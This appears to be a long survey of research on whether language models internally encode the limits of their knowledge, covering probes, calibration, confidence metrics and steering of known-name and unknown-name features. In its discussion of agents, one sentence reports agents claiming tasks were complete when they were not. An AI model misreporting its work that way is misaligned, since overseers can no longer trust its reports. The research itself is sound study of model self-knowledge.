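# Can language models internally represent the limits of their own competence?

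## What it would mean for a model to represent its own limits

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It will continue any prompt, including a question it can't answer, and the fluent falsehoods it produces in such cases are called hallucinations. Researchers have looked inside these networks for something that differs between the questions a model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. They disagree about how much of a difference there is, whether it reflects something about the model or only about the question, and whether the model uses it.

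Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name that belongs to no known athlete, it apologised and declined to answer. The fuller account on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that, without chat formatting, the model continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with pickleball. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar contrast between LeBron James and a non-existent player called Wilson Brown in Google's Gemma 2 models, and linked it to internal features that respond to familiar and unfamiliar names.

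The questions about Jordan and Batkin differ only in the surname, so whatever led the model to answer one and decline the other must have happened between reading the surname and writing the first word of the reply.

### Hidden states and probes

The network begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and Google's Gemma-4-31B has 60. Each layer adjusts every vector, partly by drawing in information from the tokens before it. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. So the network has already computed dozens of hidden states for the end of the question before the first word of an answer appears. If it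 has detected that "Batkin" is unfamiliar, those hidden states should contain some trace of that.

Researchers usually look for such a trace with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label such as "will answer correctly". A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and uses the total, *w·h + b*, as its score. Training finds the weights that best separate correct cases from incorrect ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. Geometrically, this is a search for one direction in the space of hidden states that separates the two groups.

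Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) give a clean example of the procedure in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They took 5,000 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, half that the model knew and half that it did not, split evenly between Arabic and English questions. They ran each question through the model once, recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and trained a separate linear classifier for each layer, which they tested on facts it had not seen. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was the sixteenth, halfway up. To check for shortcuts, they also tested a classifier on layer 0, where the vector still holds only the final token, and one trained with shuffled labels. Neither did better than chance. Question length and topic popularity each predicted the label only slightly.

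### Decoding, use and report

Three claims often travel together under the heading of models "knowing what they know":

- Someone with access to the hidden states can decode from them whether the model will succeed.
- The model uses that information, so that changing it changes what the model does.
- The model can report it, in words that depend on the internal state they describe.

Each of these can be true without the next. A mechanic can predict a skid from a worn tyre, even though no part of the car measures the wear.

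The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, sorts evidence about machine cognition along similar lines, into what a model does, what its activations encode, and what it causally uses. It warns that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of finding the solution in the model, and that information a probe can decode may play no part in the model's behaviour.

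Experiments with the board game Othello show how researchers test whether a network represents information and whether it uses that information. Li and colleagues trained a small network only to predict legal moves, and a probe recovered the position of the pieces from its hidden states, though the network had never received a board. That probe was nonlinear, so it might have computed the board itself. Nanda and colleagues then recovered the board with a linear probe, once they labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When the researchers altered the hidden states to flip a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This kind of intervention, in which researchers add a chosen vector to the hidden states and observe what changes, is called steering. It is the main way to test whether a network uses the information that a probe decodes.

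A model may write "I'm not certain" after an obscure question because people tend to hedge when they write about obscure things. The sentence would then be appropriate without describing anything inside the model. To show that it reports an internal state, researchers have to show that the state caused the words, and some require more than that before they call it introspection.

### What counts as competence

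All of this requires an independent measure of what the model can do. Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. Experimenters can score only performance. The standard way to test factual knowledge is to ask the same question repeatedly. A model can answer greedily, always taking the most probable next token, or it can sample, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. With sampling, the same question may get different answers on different tries.

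Gekhman, Yona and colleagues turned this variation into a scale in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question using ten prompts, each containing four worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and sixteen sampled answers per prompt.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
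| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Aijaz and colleagues use a simpler version. They sample eight answers and call a fact known if at least 75% are right, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. When they drew fresh samples, 98.9% of the unknown labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. The middle of the scale is therefore partly noise, and many experiments leave it out. The 5,000 facts Aijaz and colleagues used for their probe included no weak ones, and the unknown ones were limited to facts with no right answer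 in eight samples. Ferrando and colleagues likewise discarded names that fell between known and unknown. Leaving out the middle makes the experiment clearer but also easier than real use, where a system also gets the questions in between.

The labels also depend on how answers are graded. In a pilot by Aijaz and colleagues, the number of English questions counted as known rose from 6 to 30 out of 200 once the grader accepted alternative spellings and names. A probe trained on the stricter labels would partly learn which answers have alternative spellings or names.

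A model may know every fact a problem requires and still make a mistake in the fourth step of a calculation, so the usual test of problem solving is whether the final answer is right or the program runs correctly, again over several attempts where the budget allows. Longer tasks are handled by agents, which are models running in a loop with tools such as a browser or a file system. An agent's success depends on the state of the system when it stops, and its own account is a poor guide to that state: van Duijn and colleagues cite agents that reported tasks as complete when they were not. A model that loses track of a long task can manage it with an external notes file, so one has to specify whether a prediction of success concerns the model alone or the model with its tools.

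Estimates of competence also differ in whether they are made before or after the attempt. Before the attempt, an estimate can be based only on the question, but it can save the effort of trying. An estimate made afterwards can also use the answer and the working, and it can reveal a mistake. A probe on the last token of the prompt gives an estimate before the attempt. So does a model's advance confidence, which is its stated chance of succeeding at something it has not yet tried.

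### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose each of a model's answers has a score, taken from a probe or from the model's own words. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.5, there are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Useless scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every correct answer above every wrong one give 1.

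AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate successes from failures. Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match the actual success rate. In the example, the mean confidence is 0.70 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the model is overconfident by ten percentage points. With more questions, we would group the answers by confidence and compare mean confidence with accuracy within each group.

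Halving every score preserves their order, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but mean confidence drops to 0.35 against an accuracy of 0.60. The Brier score, the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both discrimination and calibration. It worsens from 0.19 to 0.27, when answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme case: a model that attaches 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is severely overconfident.

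Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ordering. Anyone who knows that the scores are half what they should be can double them, but rescaling the scores without changing their order can't improve a poor ordering. A user who sees "70%" on a screen and has no record of past answers to compare it with still needs the score to be calibrated.

Aijaz and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 on Gemma-4-31B. These scores are high, but they measure how well the probe separates facts the model nearly always gets right from facts it never gets right, and an AUROC means little unless we know which questions were used.

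How well a model's confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones depends partly on how good the model is at the task. Psychologists therefore use meta-d′, the task sensitivity (d′) that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives 1 when the ratings reflect all the information available for the task, and less than 1 when they reflect only some of it. Servajean and Servajean found ratios below 1 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-way classification tasks.

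### Monitoring, control and the first experiments

This vocabulary comes from psychology. In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described thinking as having two levels, an object level that does the task and a meta-level that oversees it. The meta-level monitors the object level, noticing for instance that an answer feels shaky, and controls it, for example by making it check again or give up. Monitoring can work while control fails, as when a student senses that they haven't understood a chapter but closes the book anyway. Metacognition is the umbrella term for both, but the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of it in work on language models.

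*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the distinction to 20 models. After most questions, each model had to keep or withdraw its answer. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones; for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 39 percentage points. DeepSeek R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct. Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli reads this as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring would produce the same figures. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two cases, which is a good reason to examine the model's internals.

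In another part of the test, models chose before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as a failure to regulate. That seems too harsh, because under those rules a direct answer beats a hint whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half. Sonnet scored 0.91 overall, so answering nearly everything was close to the best policy.

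Much of the later work builds on experiments in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, working at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), distinguished two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer it has proposed being true. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it assigns to knowing the answer, based on the question alone.

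"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. The paper sampled 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions and added an extra output to the network, read at the last token of the question. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know". The extra output resembles a probe, except that the entire network was trained along with it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not whether an unaltered model already represents that prediction.

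On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864, with good calibration. On types of task absent from the P(IK) training, the AUROC ranged from 0.606 for guessing the last word of a passage to 0.928 for arithmetic, and calibration was often poor. The arithmetic result resembles the halved scores in the worked example, because P(IK) ranked the questions nearly correctly but its values were at the wrong level. Training P(IK) on arithmetic and all but one of the other task types raised the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.987, but cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. P(IK) also changed with the context provided. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article preceded the question.

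Kadavath and colleagues recognized the main difficulty, that a model predicting its own success might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly (650 for model A and 826 for model B). Model A's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 0.463 on the questions it got right and 0.408 on those B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The predictions therefore reflected something specific to each model. But the difference of about six percentage points is small, given that these were the questions on which self-knowledge should have shown.

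Later work takes several positions. One is that ordinary models, without any such training, carry a correctness signal that a simple probe can read. A stronger one is that this signal affects behaviour, so altering it can make a model refuse a question it would have answered, or invent an answer to one it would have refused. Sceptics hold that the signal mostly reflects the question, and that an outside observer given the same question could predict the model's success about as well. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) argues that the model's output already shows most of what a probe can find. The most ambitious position is that models can read such states themselves and tell us about them.

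## The case that models carry a readable signal of what they know

This view assumes that by the time a model reaches the end of a question such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", it has gathered whatever it learned about Hungerford in training. The hidden state at that point should be rich in detail if the model learned a lot about the town, and vaguer if it learned nothing. If this difference looks similar for towns, films and wrestlers, a linear probe can find a single direction that separates what the model knows from what it doesn't, before the model has written a word.

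A probe's high accuracy on one set of questions is only weak evidence that a model carries a signal of what it knows. If the model does carry one, a probe trained on some subjects should work on others, its score for a question should rise once the model has learned the answer, and the signal should remain when the language changes. Researchers have tested each of these predictions.

### Building the probe

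Most of the experiments roughly follow the procedure that Aijaz and colleagues used. Researchers label questions by how the model answers them, save the hidden state at the end of each prompt, fit a linear classifier to each layer, and test it on new questions. Those who take only one answer per question label the answer right or wrong instead of labeling the question known or unknown. Keeping the two groups about equal in size helps, because otherwise a classifier that always predicts the larger group would look accurate. In a chat model, the last prompt token usually belongs to the formatting that opens the model's turn, just after the question. To test the classifier, researchers commonly split the questions into five parts and hold out each part in turn.

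The classifier can be very simple. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, take the average hidden state of the questions the model got right and subtract the average of those it got wrong. The difference, *w*, is the direction. To score a new question with hidden state *h*, they measure how far it lies along that direction from *m*, the midpoint between the two averages:

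score = (*h* − *m*)·*w* / ‖*w*‖

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (3, 2) for right answers and (1, 0) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (2, 2) and *m* is (2, 1). A new question with hidden state (3, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, 0), so it scores 2/2.83, or about 0.71. The score is positive, so the question falls on the side of the right answers.

Other researchers use logistic or ridge regression, which adjust the weights to reduce errors on the training questions. With several thousand weights and perhaps five thousand questions, such a classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Researchers use held-out questions and shuffled labels to detect this.

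They don't catch shortcuts that are real features of the questions, such as length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) removed the part of each number in the hidden state that a linear function of prompt length could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

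### The first results on unaltered models

Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole network along with their P(IK) output. In 2024, two groups trained only the classifier and left the model unchanged.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, worked mainly with Llama2-7B. They asked it for details about BBC headlines from 2020, which were probably in its training data, and from 2024, which could not have been. A small nonlinear classifier told the two apart 80% of the time. The researchers matched the headlines for length and general meaning, but the later ones may still have contained names that revealed their date. In a broader test, the model performed 15 kinds of task, including translation, summarising and number conversion, and a combination of three automatic measures determined which responses counted as hallucinations.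 The classifier predicted hallucinations from the request alone with an average accuracy of 84%. When asked whether it could respond accurately, the model nearly always answered yes.

The signal transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on question answering was right 73% of the time on new question sets but 65% on translation, and one trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering. Ji and colleagues also predicted Llama2's hallucinations from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral-7B, and accuracy on question answering fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%.

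*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) provides better evidence that the signal depends on the model. Its probe predicts what share of common questions about a subject, such as Napoleon, a model will answer correctly, without seeing the questions. The model is given the words "This document describes" followed by the name, and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of the name. Gottesman and Geva tested this on six models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, using 3,472 names with about five questions each. The predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The popularity of the name's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32.

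Gottesman and Geva then changed what the model knew by training Llama2-7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject, repeating this separately for 20 subjects. Accuracy on questions about the subject rose by 0.16 on average, and the original probe's score rose by 0.18. The subject's name was the same before and after training, so the score must depend on something in the model.

In the same experiment, the extra training also made the model worse at questions about other subjects, but those subjects' scores barely moved. For 85 of them, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. The researchers recovered nearly all the lost accuracy by copying the hidden states for the name from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping most of the layers in between. The information was still there, but the later layers had stopped turning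 it into answers. A probe of this kind seems to measure what the model has stored, which usually but not always predicts what it will say.

### A map of 791,060 facts

Aijaz and colleagues drew their 5,000 probe questions from a larger bank. GLM-5.2, which was not tested, wrote an Arabic and an English question for each of 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Five open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B) then answered every question eight times.

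For every model, most facts in the question bank were unknown. The unknown share ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even on the most popular tenth of topics, it was at least 58% for every model. The automatic grader misgraded 5% to 13% of questions, mostly by rejecting right answers, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower.

The models also tended to lack the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts in both sets by the number in at least one. Between models from different families, the sets of unknown facts overlapped at 0.75 to 0.91 and the sets of known facts at only 0.16 to 0.61, a pattern they describe as "Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private". Much of this contrast arises because the unknown sets are larger. If two models each lacked a random 80% of the facts, their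 unknown sets would overlap at 0.67 and their known sets at 0.11. Relative to chance, the known sets overlap more. In Arabic, their overlap was 5 to 12 times the expected level, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times for the unknown sets.

Still, when one model lacks a fact, another usually lacks it too. Depending on the pair, the second model lacked 76% to 99% of the facts that the first lacked, 4 to 22 percentage points above its overall share of unknowns. This affects how to interpret the probe results, because a classifier that only recognised facts too obscure for any model would already find most of a particular model's unknowns.

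The researchers trained probes on three of the five models.

| Model | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.953 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 33 of 48 | 0.923 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 of 60 | 0.890 |

Question length alone reached at most 0.58, and topic popularity at most 0.60. When the researchers matched known and unknown questions for length, the probe on Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.831. So length, or something correlated with it, may explain part of that model's 0.890, but not most of it.

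Besides leaving out the weakly known facts, the probe set held equal numbers of known and unknown ones. The real proportions are much less balanced. For Gemma-4-12B, about 65 of every 1,000 Arabic facts in the bank are known. A classifier that accepted 90% of those and 10% of the other 935 would accept about 59 facts that are known and 94 that are not, so most of the facts it accepted would not be known. Finding unknown facts is easier and doesn't require hidden states. When a model's single sampled answer was wrong, the fact was unknown 91% to 97% of the time. The probe saves the computation needed to generate that answer.

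The scores also fall as the models get larger. Llama and Gemma differ in more than size, but the drop from 0.923 to 0.890 occurs within one family. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that a larger model's knowledge is harder to read from a single hidden state. Another possible explanation is that the larger model knows more obscure facts, which resemble the facts it doesn't know.

### From trivia to other subjects

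Aijaz and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kind of question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA, a large collection of general trivia questions, and then applied them unchanged to five other question sets. They tested six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B.

They compared the probe with two alternatives. One was a classifier that received only an embedding of the question (a list of numbers that summarises its text) from a separate OpenAI model. The other was the tested model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

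| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

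On trivia, the hidden states gave no advantage. A nonlinear version of the text classifier scored 0.83 to 0.90 and beat the probe on every model. This leaves room for the objection, formalized in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), that a hidden state mixes features private to the model with features any reader could get from the question.

The probe did better when the subject changed. It beat both the text classifier and stated confidence on birth years and cities for all six models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned quirks of trivia questions, while the probe had detected something about the model that applies to other subjects. This is probably the best evidence for a general signal, but there are exceptions. The probe's margin was small on Olympic medals, and the text classifier beat it for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence also predicted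 whether its arithmetic was correct better than the probe did (0.913 to 0.835).

The probe also needed few examples: it worked reasonably well after 160 trivia questions, and after 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540. This fits the idea of a simple direction that is easy to find. But when the researchers trained probes on the smaller sets instead, the directions were mostly at right angles to one another. A probe trained on Olympic medals had found something quite different from one trained on arithmetic, perhaps a cue specific to that set. Varied training questions seem to make the direction general, though it still doesn't cover everything.

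Some of the models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. The questions they answered this way scored lowest on the scale, below those they answered incorrectly. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring questions asked for the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which it got right, and of A. A. Milne, which it gave as 1892 instead of 1882. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this to mean that the direction captures confidence as well as correctness. But they had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when training the probe, so it may have learned some of this pattern directly.

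The direction learned from trivia questions did not predict which problems the models would solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, which suggests that they answered without writing out their working. Probes trained on GSM8K itself classified about two thirds of the problems correctly, so the failure had more to do with the trivia direction than with mathematics.

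Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and got better results. Averaged over three datasets, including GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.84 for greedy answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.79 for those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The AUROC dropped when a model reasoned at length before answering. With GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. One would expect this drop in AUROC if much of the outcome depends on reasoning the model has not yet done when the probe is applied. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe misses.

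### One fact but not another

A probe could sort many of these questions by name, scoring Einstein high and obscure wrestlers low. But models often know one thing about a subject and not another. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) collected facts about footballers, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of 3,669 names, Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one attribute and missed at least one other. They therefore labelled pairs of names and attributes, such as the film *Inception* and its director.

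One study judged what a model knew from how it ranked every possible token, rather than from sampled answers. A correct answer counted as "known" if more of its tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30%, and as "forgotten" if the reverse held. A linear probe at the end of the prompt separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90 on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. This label is generous, because a token ranked 400th counts towards "known" even though the model would almost certainly write something else. The probe therefore separated answers the model ranked as relatively likely from those it ranked as very unlikely, which is a wider gap than the one between right and wrong answers.

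For Gemma 2 2B, the probe classified 82% of the pairs correctly, against 51% for a baseline that ignores the hidden states. Adding quotation marks around the name, or an unrelated sentence in front, lowered this only to about 80%. Putting the same fact first as a question lowered it to 76%. Adding three other facts about the same subject lowered it to 65%, which is odd if the signal concerns only the fact being tested. Tamoyan and colleagues think the extra facts dilute the signal.

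They also tracked the signal through training, using Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate versions. In Pythia 1.4B, probe accuracy started at the baseline, rose early in training and soon levelled off. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had almost no signal, with an AUROC of 0.55. AUROC was 0.84 at 1.4 billion parameters and only 0.85 at 12 billion.

Pythia's training text is public, so researchers can check whether a name appears in it. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, paired real names with invented ones of similar background and searched the text for samples of both. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, and the median invented name at most twice. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe applied at the end of the name distinguished real names from invented ones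 with an AUROC above 0.9.

The models made little use of this information. Given an invented cyclist and the words "was born in", they still strongly favored a specific place over a safe phrase such as "a region in his country". Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models contain the information needed for a more cautious answer, but that nothing connects it to their choice of words.

Across these experiments, the signal does not steadily strengthen or weaken with model size. It appears only above some minimum size, and in the trivia experiments it was most consistent in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. As size increased, it levelled off in Pythia and weakened across the two Gemma-4 models. The experiments used different labels and questions, so nobody can confidently extrapolate from them to much larger models.

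### The same boundary in different languages

If the signal concerns the fact and not its wording, it should look similar in every language the model handles. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* with pairs of questions such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?", the second of which has a false premise. They translated these pairs into eight languages and trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

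On the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained in English correctly classified 89% of English questions as sound or faulty, but only 79% of Khmer ones. Shifting one language's hidden states by the difference between the two languages' averages removed much of this gap. A matrix fitted to translated pairs of questions, which approximately converts a question's hidden state in one language into its hidden state in the other, removed nearly all of it. The languages appear to share one arrangement of sound and faulty questions, shifted and stretched from one language to the next.

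The labels here mark a fault in the question, so they are the same for every model, whatever the model knows. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a probe can predict a model's own mistakes in Khmer.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that the models underuse the signal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly handled 31% of the false-premise questions in English and 20% in Vietnamese. A hint that the premise might be false raised these rates to 42% and 44%. But the comparison covers only false-premise questions, so a hint that made the model more likely to reject any premise, true or false, would also raise the scores.

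Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. Models carried a signal of whether a problem was solvable that was shared across languages, but what they wrote often disagreed with it. The study used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by a missing or contradictory condition, in English, French and Greek. Its probe predicted solvability from hidden states in the model's written working rather than from the end of the question. On all six models, one probe for all three languages did at least as well as separate probes. On unsolvable problems in English, Gemma-4-31B's written conclusion matched the probe's only 27% of the time. This rose to 76% when the prompt added that the model could declare a problem unsolvable.

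The gaps between languages are widest in how often models express ignorance of facts they don't know. For each such fact, Aijaz and colleagues checked whether any of the model's eight answers was a form of "I don't know".

| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |

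Llama-3.1-8B also has the highest probe score, 0.953 for a single classifier covering both languages. Its hidden states can therefore be used to separate most of the facts it knows from those it lacks, at least in clear cases. But the model answered "I don't know" ten times as often in Arabic as in English, so those answers must depend on more than the information the probe reads. Probing cannot show whether they depend on that information at all.

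## Evidence that recognising a name changes what the model does

The most thorough tests of whether a model uses an internal signal of its own limits involve name recognition. Chat models decline some questions about obscure people, films and places, so experimenters have a clear behaviour to switch on or off.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds a direction for a label that someone chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without any labels. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that learns to rewrite each hidden state *h* as a sum of a few vectors from a large collection:

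*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each vector *d* is a feature, and its activation *a* is the amount of that feature in the hidden state. The constant *b* is the same for every hidden state. The collection holds more features than the hidden state has numbers, but the autoencoder sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the hidden state and the sum, plus a penalty for every activation that isn't zero. As a result, only a few features are active for each token, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as a sentiment or a topic. Adding α*d* to the hidden state raises that feature's activation, so every feature can also be used as a steering vector.

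### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of the Gemma 2 models. They took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

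For each feature, they then counted how often it was active at the last token of a name:

separation score = share of unknown names where it is active − share of known names where it is active

A feature that was active on 70% of unknown films and 10% of known ones would score 0.60 for films, the difference between the two rates. To find features for known names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types, so one that worked for films but not for songs would rank low. They also dropped features that were active on more than 2% of ordinary text.

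In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked across all four types were also in the middle layers. The best unknown-name feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

As a check, the researchers tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-name feature on 6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. On a large sample of web text, the features' activations had almost no correlation with how predictable each token was. This suggests that the features don't only register improbable text, which was a concern because the words of a famous title are easy to predict.

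### Steering the chat model

All these features came from the base model, which has only learned to continue text. Google trained the chat version further, partly on examples that encourage it to refuse when it lacks the information. Ferrando and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names, and it refused some of them. When they added the unknown-name feature at the end of the name and at the formatting tokens after the question, the model refused nearly all of them, and it also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player.

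Adding the known-name feature instead had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. It could still make the model invent facts, as it did about Wilson Brown, whom the model would otherwise have declined to describe. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-name direction.

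A feature from the base model controls refusals in the chat model, so the model probably learned to recognise names before it learned to refuse. Refusal training seems to have connected this existing signal to a new behaviour, which is easier than creating a new way to detect ignorance.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens and give some tokens more weight than others. When Gemma 2 2B completes a fact, early heads gather the name into its last token, and later heads copy attributes from there to the end of the prompt. For example, two of the later heads extract words such as "Clippers" and "NBA" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. These heads give more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for known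 names, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the top unknown-name feature beat only one of ten random features at reducing attention, though the second-best unknown-name feature beat nine.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how recognising a name might lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to an answer. They built a replacement for parts of the network from 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They treated each map as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in the real model.

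For the question about Michael Batkin's sport, the map looked roughly like this:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" group has the stronger effect, and the reply begins with an apology.

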